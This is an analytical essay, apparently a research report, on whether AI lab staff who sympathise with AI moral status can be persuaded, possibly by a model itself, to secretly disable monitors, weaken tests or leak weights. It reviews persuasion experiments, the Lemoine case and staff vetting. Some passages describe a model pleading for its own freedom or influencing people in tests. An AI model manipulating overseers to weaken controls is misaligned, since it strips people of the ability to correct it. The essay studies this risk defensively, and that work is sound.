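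The comparison with the bomb also fails because anyone with enough computers can run a published model immediately, whereas Hall helped one government, which still needed factories, uranium and several years to build a weapon. Two nuclear powers may deter each other because each knows whom to retaliate against, but thousands of anonymous users are much harder to deter.

The 2026 letter defends a developer's freedom to publish its own model. OpenAI could sign it and still keep its best weights secret. Even if the letter is entirely right, its argument does not extend to an employee who copies those weights out of the company.

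### What a secret act would also require

Each of these arguments ends with a policy. To conclude that one person should secretly break a control, an employee would need at least four more premises:

1. The employee can verify the claim that justifies the act.
2. The open routes are exhausted.
3. Someone can undo the act if it turns out to be a mistake.
4. Whoever made the argument has no interest in the outcome, or someone independent has confirmed it.

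Claims about an AI's moral status are the hardest to verify. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a model under development, was sentient. Its replies to him had included "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, few experts have agreed with him. Lemoine made his claim public, so others could examine and reject it. If he had secretly released the model, nobody could have corrected him in time.

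Philosophical progress may not solve this problem soon. A reader's reply to Carlsmith on the page for *The stakes of AI moral status* predicts that various groups will become overconfident that they have found the answer. Sincere confidence would then be a poor substitute for verification. The same applies to the harm from delay, *d*, because an employee who feels certain about it has no better way to measure it than anyone else.

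The more people who can disable a control on their own, the more likely it is that one of them will do so by mistake. Suppose 100 employees can each disable a necessary control, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that it should be disabled. The chance that at least one of them reaches that conclusion is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. If most of the 100 have seen the same evidence and left the control alone, an employee who wants to disable it should take their restraint as a sign that he may be wrong.

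Staff at an AI company have rarely exhausted the open routes for seeking change. The two letters of July 2026 show that staff can publicly ask for more caution and that companies can publicly ask for more openness. These routes also remain after a defeat. Some US states, as MINT Lab notes, have moved to ban legal personhood for AI, but supporters of AI rights can still campaign to change the law. The premise that open routes are exhausted is more plausible at a lab that punishes dissent, although its staff may still be able to resign, go to a regulator or speak publicly.

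Some ways of weakening controls are harder to undo than others. Nobody can recall model weights once strangers have copied them. A colleague can switch a monitor back on, but that will not reveal what the model did while the monitor was off. If an employee quietly weakens a test, that is easier to undo, because the company can rerun the test properly if someone notices before it relies on the result.

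A model that argues for its own freedom may have goals of its own, in which case it could benefit from persuading the employee. If it has none, its plea may simply reflect its training, as Suleyman suggests. Either way, the plea is not good evidence that freeing the model is right. A commenter on *Mustafa Suleyman's seemingly conscious AI post* would treat it as "a 5-alarm fire for AI safety" when an AI first wins over skeptics with a sustained argument for its own consciousness. That may be too strong, since a model with something to gain can still be right, but its argument then needs support from someone who has nothing to gain and whom the model did not choose.

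Labs are interested parties too. Carlsmith describes someone working in AI who seemed to object to the idea that AIs have moral status on the grounds that it is convenient to use them however people like. Fortune's *Microsoft AI CEO Suleyman is worried about AI psychosis* (2025) points out that companies have a commercial motive to build some of the humanlike features that Suleyman warns about. An employee may be right to distrust the company's judgment, but that is a reason to involve an outsider rather than trust the model.

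Some secret acts in history are still justifiable under these premises. Fritz Kolbe could not take back the documents he passed on, but he could see what the Nazi regime was doing and could not safely oppose it openly. A lab employee might face a case just as clear. But a skilled manipulator would try to make an ordinary case feel like Kolbe's, by claiming that there is certainly a victim, that managers will not listen and that the employee must act urgently.

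### When the case for open change survives

An employee who openly proposes a change does not need to establish all four premises in advance, because colleagues can check the claim, allow for the interests of whoever made it, and refuse if the change looks irreversible. The proposal deserves serious consideration if its premises are plausible, its likely benefits justify the risk, and people other than its author decide. If a model supplied the argument, the employee should say so.

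Suleyman reports, for example, that in February 2026 Anthropic held a "retirement interview" with Claude Opus 3, an older model, and gave it a blog after it expressed a wish to keep sharing its thoughts. He objects that this treats a model as if it had feelings. He may be right, but the company acted publicly and can close the blog at any time. Even a small chance that the model has interests could justify such a minor concession.

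Replacing a slow test can also be justified if the lab compares the new test with the old one before relying on it. Publishing the weights of the most capable model is much harder to defend, even when people argue for it openly, because no later vote can reverse it. Supporters would need strong evidence about what malicious users could do with the model, preferably from testers the company does not control.

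A proposal to end all monitoring because it wrongs the model would also remove one of the lab's main ways of finding out whether the change was a mistake. A better proposal would temporarily reduce the monitoring that seems most objectionable, keep the records needed to judge the result, and specify in advance which findings would lead the lab to restore it.

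## Measuring whether sympathy makes people easier to persuade

An argument for weakening a control becomes a security problem when it leads someone to act in secret. Sympathizers can be riskier than their colleagues even if they are no easier to persuade, because they start closer to acting.

Across a whole workforce, the difference can be large. Suppose people act once their willingness reaches 90 on a 100-point scale, and a message raises everyone's score by 10 points. Before the message, sympathizers average 70 and everyone else averages 50. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of people within 10 points of their group's average.

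| Group | Average before the message | Share at 90 or above | Average after the message | Share at 90 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathizers | 70 | 2.3% | 80 | 15.9% |
| Others | 50 | 0.003% | 60 | 0.13% |

The message leads about one in seven sympathizers to act, but only about one in 750 of the others. A researcher who counted only the people who acted might conclude that sympathizers were 100 times easier to persuade, even though the message moved both groups by the same amount. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to measure how far the message moves people as well as whether they act.

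### What psychologists know about prior beliefs

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Every student read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting it does not. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and both said afterward that they held their original view more strongly.

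People also check welcome news less carefully. In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez reported an experiment where students tested their own saliva with a strip of paper. Students who thought the strip showed a health problem took longer to accept the result and repeated the test more often than students who thought it showed they were healthy. An employee who already believes that monitoring is cruel might likewise accept a weak argument against it without checking it carefully.

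However, people who check arguments carelessly are not always easier to persuade. Someone who already accepts a conclusion has little to learn from another argument for it, while a skeptic may find a reason they had never considered.

Some of the most striking claims about motivated reasoning have also failed to replicate. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a "backfire effect", in which reading that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction made conservatives more likely to believe that it did. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported in 2019 that they had tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no backfire. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock studied the death penalty again, along with gun control and the minimum wage, and found no sign that opposing evidence hardened people's views.

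In his 2022 book *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock brought together many experiments of this kind and found that people on opposite sides of an issue usually move in the same direction and by similar amounts. This is the pattern in the table above, where sympathizers are riskier only because of where they start. It is a sensible default for lab staff too, but the evidence is mainly about Americans' opinions on public policy, and changing an opinion is much easier than getting someone to break a rule.

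On a 100-point scale, a sympathizer who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points, while someone who starts at 40 can rise by 60. This ceiling effect makes sympathizers look harder to persuade than they are. Counting only the people who cross a threshold makes sympathizers look easier to persuade than they are, because they start closer to it.

### How far AI can move opinions

AI models can now change people's minds in text conversations more effectively than expert humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the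 issues and spent about eight hours preparing, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Lab staff might catch more false claims about AI than the public would, but even an expert would struggle to check the 37 claims the AI made in an average conversation.

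AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. An employee who uses a model every day could hear an argument again before its effect faded, but Hackenburg and colleagues left open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

The experiments did compare people by their prior opinion, which is the closest they come to testing sympathizers. AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started with fairly low agreement (25th percentile), but only 3.7 points among those who started with fairly high agreement (75th percentile). This doesn't support the idea that people who already lean an AI's way are especially easy for it to persuade. But those people had less room to rise, and the figures show AI's lead over humans, not its whole effect on each group.

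The same experiments suggest that skeptics can often be persuaded. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

Voters showed a similar pattern in an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election, described by Smithsonian Magazine. Participants spent about six minutes with a chatbot that favored either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Talking to a bot that favored their own candidate strengthened their preference. But talking to a bot that favored the other candidate moved Trump supporters almost four points toward Harris and Harris supporters more than two points toward Trump.

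In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), each of 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it.

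Starting everyone near the middle avoids ceiling effects and makes the two directions easy to compare. But it leaves out committed believers and skeptics, the people a lab would want to compare.

Costello and colleagues also looked for traits that predicted how much people would change their views. Attitudes toward AI mattered most. People who trusted AI more shifted further in either direction, while frequent users of AI shifted less. Political views and religiosity made no reliable difference. Lab staff use AI constantly, which might make them harder to persuade than the public, though people who use AI for a living may differ from ordinary frequent users. Trust is different from sympathy, since an employee can pity a model and still doubt its answers.

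The new beliefs were easy to reverse. In the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy then talked to another model that corrected the false claims, and their belief fell below its starting level. An employee who keeps a model's argument secret will miss any similar correction that colleagues might have offered.

Persuasion seems to be much weaker when a model can argue only if the subject comes up naturally. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert persuasion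 moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while the open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. A lab may be an exception, because people who build safety tests and monitors talk to models about those subjects all day, while most people rarely ask a chatbot about economic policy. The covert chatbot experiment cannot show what happens when a model keeps encouraging a conviction that an employee already has, because the chatbot always argued against what its user believed.

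### From a changed opinion to an act

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence. When participants received another bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier persuasion by fundraisers or AI had no detectable effect on donations.

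Advice from AI does not always change behavior. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, also asked participants to decide on a donation, after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. People found the AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but their donations did not differ. Hackenburg's AI had instructions to raise money and Cheung's was there to give advice, which may explain the different results.

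*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study by several members of Hackenburg's team, measured both attitudes and political behavior and found sizable effects on behavior. In discussing that study, Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and behavior can be uncorrelated. How well an argument convinces lab staff that a control is unfair might therefore be a poor predictor of whether it would make someone disable that control.

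Costello and colleagues found another gap between believing and acting. In their last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory and said how likely they were to share it. Three of the four models that argued for the theories raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The share of people willing to post in support rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, too little to rule out chance. (The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions.)

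People may hold back from posting a dubious claim because they could look foolish. An employee who secretly switches off a monitor risks that embarrassment only if caught, but being caught could also end their career. Neither a social media post nor a £1 donation involves betraying an employer, so the effect of AI persuasion on such betrayal remains unknown.

### Attachment and belief in AI consciousness

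Using an AI can itself create sympathy. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted an open model to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation.

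After a month, people who had used the warmer versions saw their AI as more of a friend and less of a tool than people who had used the colder ones did, by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. They also felt sadder when conversations ended. Their belief that AI systems really are conscious was about 5 points higher, although most participants still thought AI systems are not conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that belief.

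An employee can therefore start work with no particular feeling for AI and develop one through daily use, so the work itself can start the chain that leads from belief to a failed control. Kirk and colleagues did not test whether attachment made people easier to persuade. Their closest measure was self-reported reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice. It was less than 3 points higher among people who used the warmer versions.

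Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested whether people who think an AI is conscious are more likely to follow its advice. They asked 410 Americans how conscious ChatGPT was, and how capable it was of various thoughts and feelings. Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT, which actually came from earlier participants, and could change their own.

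People who thought ChatGPT was conscious were no more likely to follow its advice, and there was strong evidence against a positive link. People who thought it had feelings followed its advice slightly less often, while those who considered it intelligent followed it more. However, people who saw ChatGPT as more conscious also reported trusting it more in general, so a survey of trust alone would have led researchers to the wrong conclusion about their behavior.

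This study is the best available evidence against the idea that sympathizers are generally easier to persuade, but it tested factual questions unrelated to ChatGPT's interests. Believing that a model can suffer could be a reason to give in when it says that monitoring hurts, even though it is no reason to trust the model's knowledge of populations. The study also measured a correlation, so some other difference between believers and doubters could be hiding an effect.

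A sense that AI has a mind might even make people harder to persuade. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which he and his colleagues had every participant talk to an AI but told some of them that it was a person. Those who were told it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many saw no point in arguing, because they assumed that an AI's position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion. An employee who sees a model as a real partner might argue with it more, as they would with a colleague, and so be harder to persuade. Nobody appears to have tested this.

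In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed eight experts for the research organization FAR.AI. The experts were also divided on whether an emotional bond with an AI would sway lab staff. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that models sometimes try to influence people during simulated tests.

### Blake Lemoine

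In the best-known case of a model persuading someone inside an AI company, Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded that LaMDA was sentient. According to a June 2022 profile by Nitasha Tiku in the Washington Post, he began talking to the model in the fall of 2021 to check whether it would produce discriminatory or hateful language. He noticed that it generated text about its rights and personhood.

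One exchange particularly impressed Lemoine. He had suggested that a robot bound to obey humans was like a slave, and LaMDA asked how a butler differed from a slave. When he answered that a butler gets paid, LaMDA replied that it did not need money because it was an AI. Lemoine took this as a sign that the model understood its own needs.

In April 2022, Lemoine sent executives a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?" Google investigated his claims and rejected them. He then invited a lawyer to represent the model and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. The company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Before he lost access to his account, he emailed about 200 colleagues to say that LaMDA was sentient and to ask them to take good care of it in his absence. He published an edited transcript of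 his conversations with the model that June, and Google fired him in July.

No public report suggests that Lemoine copied LaMDA, tampered with its training or disabled a safeguard. He openly asked Google to get LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. He broke a confidentiality rule, but he had first taken his concern to his managers, and he published under his own name. Although he believed that Google was mistreating a person, he chose advocacy and something close to whistleblowing over secretly working around its controls.

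The case also cannot show whether prior belief made Lemoine easier to persuade, because there is no record of how he would have reacted without it. He was an ordained Christian mystic priest and said he had reached his conclusion about LaMDA as a priest rather than as a scientist. Tiku suggested that his background may have predisposed him to believe in the model.

Lemoine's colleague Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, offers a rough comparison. He wrote in The Economist that talking to LaMDA had made him feel "the ground shift" under his feet, and that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. Yet he was one of the two people who reviewed Lemoine's claims and dismissed them. Evidently, someone can be deeply impressed by a model without accepting that it is a person.

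Lemoine's restraint is reassuring, but he is only one person, and he became famous because he spoke out. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) mentions several high-profile incidents in which members of the public took extreme actions after becoming closely attached to a chatbot. These incidents do not show that attachment caused the actions, and the people involved did not have access to a lab's controls.

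### The missing experiment

None of these studies sorted people by their sympathy for AI, gave them an argument for weakening a control, and then observed what they did in response, though an experiment could do all three.

Researchers would measure participants' beliefs about AI, preferably weeks in advance and among unrelated questions, so that nobody guessed the purpose. They would recruit equal numbers of sympathizers and non-sympathizers. Half of each group, chosen at random, would talk to a model arguing that monitoring harms it. The other half would have an equally long conversation about something unrelated.

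Everyone would then do a simulated job supervising an AI agent. A monitor would protect other participants' earnings, and the rules would forbid switching it off without permission. Participants could leave the monitor on, openly ask for its removal, or secretly disable it. The open option is essential because an experiment that allowed only obedience or sabotage would either count someone like Lemoine as a saboteur or miss his objection.

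The main result would be the difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction:

interaction = (sympathizers with argument − sympathizers without) − (others with argument − others without)

The table shows two invented results, with the percentage of each group that secretly disabled the monitor.

| Result | Sympathizers without argument | Sympathizers with argument | Others without argument | Others with argument | Interaction |
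|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathizers only start closer | 10% | 15% | 4% | 9% | 0 points |
| Sympathizers are easier to persuade | 4% | 15% | 4% | 9% | 6 points |

In the top row, sympathizers disable the monitor more often than the others whether or not they hear the argument, and the argument raises the rate by 5 points in both groups. In the bottom row, the two groups disable the monitor at the same rate without the argument, but hearing it raises the rate by 11 points among sympathizers and 5 among the others.

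Real results would be harder to interpret, because sympathizers who start close to the threshold can produce an interaction even if the argument moves everyone equally. Researchers should also ask participants to rate their willingness to disable the monitor on a 100-point scale, before and after the conversation. If sympathizers still moved further than other people who started at the same level, their starting point could not explain the difference. The first rating should be one of several about workplace rules, so that it does not reveal what the experiment is testing.

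A third conversation, in which the model argues that the monitor wastes money and doesn't mention its own interests, would help identify what sympathizers respond to. If sympathizers were persuaded more than others by both arguments, they might be more trusting of AI or less attached to rules. If they were persuaded more only when the model said that monitoring harmed it, sympathy would be the more likely reason.

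Sympathizers might still differ from other people in unmeasured ways. This isn't a problem for a lab that only wants to know which group is riskier, but a lab that hopes to reduce the risk by changing beliefs needs to know whether the belief causes it. Researchers could try to create sympathy in randomly chosen people, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmer models. But a month of conversation moved belief in AI consciousness by only about 5 points and also increased attachment, so it would be difficult to tell whether belief or attachment made people easier to persuade.

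The biggest practical obstacle is the number of people. Suppose the researchers want to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is small but could matter. If about 10% of people disable the monitor, this is a difference of 6 percentage points. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, at the usual 5% significance level. To compare people who heard the argument with people who did not, they need

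4 × 7.85 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 800 people

where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. For an interaction of the same size, they need

16 × 7.85 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 3,100 people

The number quadruples because each of the two differences comes from only half the participants, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one difference from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting an interaction half as large would take more than 12,000 people. If only 10% of participants were sympathizers, instead of half, detecting the original interaction would take about 8,700. Including the conversation about wasted money would require still more participants.

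Few labs have 3,100 people with sensitive access, and even fewer could persuade them all to take part. Levy and colleagues, who want to see experiments on human participants, warn that lab employees are in high demand and hard to recruit. With 300 volunteers, researchers could reliably detect an interaction only if it were about 0.65 standard deviations or larger. That is nearly twice the total effect of the openly persuasive conversation in the study by Velez and colleagues. If a small study found no difference between sympathizers and their colleagues, it would therefore provide almost no evidence that there isn't one.

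The main experiment would have to use people outside the labs, such as software engineers and other AI researchers. Recruiting on this scale is realistic for the general public. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes two years of research with more than 80,000 participants. A smaller study inside a lab could check how close its own staff are to the threshold. An independent team would have to run it and keep individual answers from the employer, or few people would admit to disabling anything. Afterward, the researchers should explain the deception and correct any false claims, as Costello and colleagues did.

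Even a large experiment would be better at measuring common tendencies than rare behavior. If one person in 1,000 would secretly break a real control, a sample of 3,100 would include about three such people, far too few to show whether sympathy influenced them.

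## Screening staff for their beliefs

Nobody has measured whether sympathy for AI makes lab staff easier to persuade, but a lab might try to keep sympathizers away from its most important controls without waiting for an answer. Governments have screened people in this way for more than 75 years, looking for foreign allegiance and political extremism.

### How the US government judges allegiance

People who need access to US secrets fill in a long form about their lives, investigators check it, and an official called an adjudicator decides whether to trust the applicant. Adjudicators follow the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which cover 13 areas of concern, including debt, drug use, crime and foreign influence. The guidelines are still in force, and administrative judge Harvey (2026) applied them in *ISCR Case No. 25-01240* when he denied a clearance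 over foreign influence, finances and personal conduct.

Guideline A, on allegiance to the United States, comes closest to a test of belief. It states that there is "no positive test for allegiance", so adjudicators look for warning signs. These include supporting or advocating sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition. "Sympathy" with people who commit such acts, or with groups that use illegal means to influence the government, can also disqualify an applicant. A radical opinion therefore does not disqualify an applicant by itself, but approval of people who break the law for it may. At an AI lab, the equivalent warning sign would be admiration for someone who had secretly released a model, rather than a belief that models can suffer.

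Adjudicators must also consider the whole person, including how serious and recent the conduct was, what motivated it and whether it is likely to happen again. Applicants can answer a concern about allegiance by showing, for example, that they did not know of a group's unlawful aims and left when they learned of them. Adjudicators resolve any remaining doubt against the applicant.

A 2023 case shows how hard it is to separate belief from conduct. A week after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, a service member at an overseas base reported a defense contractor's car with stickers for QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal, and the Three Percenters, a label that some militias use. Military investigators concluded within two days that the contractor was not an insider threat, but the commander of US forces in the country barred him from its bases for ten years. The contractor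 lost his job and, by his own estimate, about $100,000.

In *ISCR Case No. 22-00849*, Judge Loughran (2023) granted the contractor eligibility for a clearance. Loughran reasoned that believing a small armed force can overthrow a tyranny is not a problem in itself, since "That belief worked in 1776," but that it becomes one when people think the US government is the tyranny. He found that the contractor's interest in QAnon had associated him with people who supported violence, but that he had never meant to support violence himself. The contractor also testified that he had been misinformed about QAnon and wanted nothing more to do with it, so the ruling does not show that a committed believer would have kept his clearance.

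In practice, government vetting is mostly about debts and dishonesty, and cases about allegiance are rare. This case was one of only two that year to involve the allegiance guideline at the Defense Department's hearings office, according to ClearanceJobsBlog's *Contractor Overcomes QAnon and Three-Percenter Concerns to Get Clearance*. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* summarizes a set of 486 clearance denials for contractors in 2017. Money problems featured in 378 of them, and allegiance was not among the listed grounds. Financial issues also outnumbered all others combined in 627 more recent appeals that ClearanceJobs reviewed.

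EASI Consult (2009), in a review for the US government, also found no study showing that evidence about a person's allegiance predicts later security violations. None of the 1,084 applicants in one sample had a significant allegiance problem, whereas 46% of the 37 recent spies in Herbig's 2008 data had shown allegiance to another country or cause. This difference suggests that allegiance may help predict spying, but nobody knows how many of those spies had shown such allegiance when officials first cleared them.

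### The loyalty program

The US government once screened for belief on a far larger scale. President Truman created the federal loyalty program in March 1947, after several espionage cases involving federal workers and under pressure from a newly Republican Congress. *Executive Order 9835* (Truman Library) allowed departments to dismiss anyone they had "reasonable grounds" to believe disloyal. The evidence could include "sympathetic association" with any group the Attorney General had listed as subversive, and investigators could withhold the names of informants.

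In 1951 Truman lowered the standard to "reasonable doubt" of loyalty, which effectively made employees prove their innocence, according to *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*. President Eisenhower's 1953 order shifted the focus from loyalty to security, partly because he thought Truman had been too relaxed about supposed risks such as gay employees. The guidelines now forbid discrimination based on sexual orientation.

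The program screened more than five million federal workers between 1947 and 1956. An estimated 2,700 lost their jobs and 12,000 resigned, according to the Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program*. Some who resigned may have been disloyal and afraid of exposure, but many left because they refused to let officials question their politics. Seth Richardson, who chaired the program's review board, told a Senate subcommittee in 1950 that its investigations had found no cases of espionage. The program may still have deterred some spies or driven them out, but its records would not show this.

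The screening also spread well beyond spies. *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism* (Handler, 2026) describes hearings that relied heavily on gossip and rumor, and quotes a senator worried about "men of leftist thinking" in government. Truman and the officials who ran the program feared intrusive investigations would drive away skilled staff. Lloyd Garrison, a former head of the National Labor Relations Board, thought even an employee whom investigators cleared would be "deeply damaged for a long, long time to come".

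Courts reversed some of the dismissals. The State Department cleared the diplomat John Service, but the review board overruled it and he lost his job in 1951. In 1957 the Supreme Court found that the department had broken its own hearing rules, but it avoided deciding whether the government could dismiss people for their politics. Handler argues that the program ended up strengthening the rights of federal employees, because officials and courts had to develop rules on notice, lawyers, evidence and appeals. A lab that screened for beliefs would face the same disputes, and it would have no such rules unless it wrote its own.

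### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War. The Army cleared him in 1943 despite his many communist friends and relatives. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance, and a three-member board heard his case the following spring.

The board unanimously found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because he had been unenthusiastic about the hydrogen bomb. The commission then voted four to one against him on narrower grounds, citing his associations and defects in his character. Some of his misconduct was real, since in 1943 he had lied to security officers about a friend who had approached him on behalf of the Soviets.

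The Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 security hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer was badly unfair. The FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers, and the commission's lawyer used classified documents that the defense could not see. In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision to revoke his clearance, saying the commission had violated its own regulations.

Klaus Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, and MI5 had a report on file that he was a communist. A rule against communist ties would have excluded Fuchs, who was a spy, but also the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, who is not known to have given away any secrets.

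### What labs check and what experts propose

Most technology companies check little more than criminal records and past employment, according to Gekker and colleagues. But the Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their vetting of staff and applicants because of concerns about Chinese espionage. That concern is about foreign governments rather than opinions on AI. Michael Druggan attributed his departure from xAI to his posts about AI philosophy, which suggests that a lab may also act informally on a belief once an employee has made it public.

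Gekker and colleagues propose adapting government clearances for people who handle model weights, training data and other sensitive research. Investigators would look at finances, foreign contacts, drug use, mental health treatment, employment and social media, and some people might have to take a polygraph. More sensitive work would require a higher clearance. One version would extend government clearances to AI researchers, while another would borrow parts of the process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. Labs with cleared staff could also receive classified warnings about threats.

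The agenda mentions ideology as one reason an insider might steal a lab's secrets, but it does not propose asking staff what they think about AI. Social media checks could reveal such views anyway, and someone would have to decide what to do with them. Experts ranked the proposal tenth for cost-effectiveness, based on ratings from 14 workshop participants, who judged its importance, and seven other people, who judged its difficulty. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict vetting could slow research and make labs less attractive to talented people.

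They recommend repeating the checks periodically, and past cases support this. A bipartisan commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that most security breaches come from people who decide to spy after receiving a clearance (Government Executive's *Panel* (1997)). Beliefs about AI may change faster than political loyalties, since the models change every few months.

### An invented lab of 3,000 people

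Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, three of whom would secretly break a control. Suppose also that 900 of the employees hold a strong view about AI that makes them five times as likely as their colleagues to do so. These numbers are invented, and the multiplier of five is generous, because no study has shown that any belief about AI raises the risk.

If *p* is the risk for each of the other 2,100 employees, then

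2,100 × *p* + 900 × 5*p* = 3

which makes *p* 1 in 2,200. The 900 believers account for 2.05 of the three cases and everyone else for 0.95. Removing all 900 would therefore cost the jobs of about 440 innocent people for each case avoided, and would leave almost a third of the risk.

| How many times riskier believers are | Cases among the 900 | Innocent people removed per case avoided | Share of the risk left |
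|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 0.9 | 999 | 70% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 649 | 54% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 439 | 32% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 369 | 19% |
| 20 | 2.7 | 334 | 10% |

A higher multiplier helps little. Even if all three offenders were believers, the lab would still remove 299 innocent people for each case it avoided, because only three people in 3,000 would ever act. In the top row, removing 900 people chosen at random would avoid 0.9 cases because fewer people would have access.

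The lab would presumably need to fill the empty jobs. If it replaced all 900 with people who did not hold the view, the new staff would bring some risk of their own, and 45% of the original risk would remain.

So far the example assumes that the lab knows who the believers are. In reality it would have to ask its staff, and believers who intend to break a control have the most reason to lie. Suppose a questionnaire identifies 80% of the harmless believers but only 25% of the believers who would act, and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

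| | Would never act | Would act |
|---|---|---|
| Believers flagged | 718 of 898 | 0.51 of 2.05 |
| Others flagged | 105 of 2,099 | 0.05 of 0.95 |
| Total flagged | 823 | 0.56 |

The lab would now remove about 1,470 innocent people for each case avoided, and 81% of the risk would remain. The questionnaire does worse than choosing people at random because it mainly catches honest believers.

The government's experience suggests that lying is a realistic concern. Of the 486 contractors in the 2017 denials, 165 had received temporary clearances before their investigations were complete. Jones reports that 151 of those 165 got them only because they had failed to disclose relevant information. Most of that information probably concerned money or conduct, which investigators can check against records, but no record would show what an engineer privately thinks about a model's feelings.

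### Legal limits

The First Amendment restrains the US government, not private companies, so an American lab has more freedom than a federal agency to act on what its staff believe. State law can limit that freedom. California, where many leading labs are based, forbids employers to control their employees' political activities or threaten to fire them over those activities. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the state's Supreme Court interpreted political activity to include openly supporting a cause. An employee who campaigned for AI rights, or for faster AI development, could probably rely on this law. Someone who told an interviewer that a model might be conscious would have a weaker claim, because that is not obviously political activity.

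A questionnaire could also cause legal problems. In *Soroka v. Dayton Hudson* (1991), a California appeals court ruled against Target's psychological test for security guards, which included questions about religion and sexual orientation. The court saw no evidence that the answers had any bearing on job performance. The case is weak as precedent because the parties settled while the state's Supreme Court was reviewing it, but a lab that asked about AI consciousness would also have trouble showing that the answers were relevant to the job. Federal law also bars most private employers from giving applicants lie detector tests.

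Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate on the basis of religion. Federal regulations define religion to include moral beliefs held as strongly as traditional religious ones, although purely political or economic views do not count. Blake Lemoine, who said he had concluded as a priest that Google's model was a person, would have had a better claim to protection than an accelerationist who wants faster economic growth. Protection for the belief would not have entitled him to disable a control. Employers must accommodate religious practice unless doing so would substantially burden the business.

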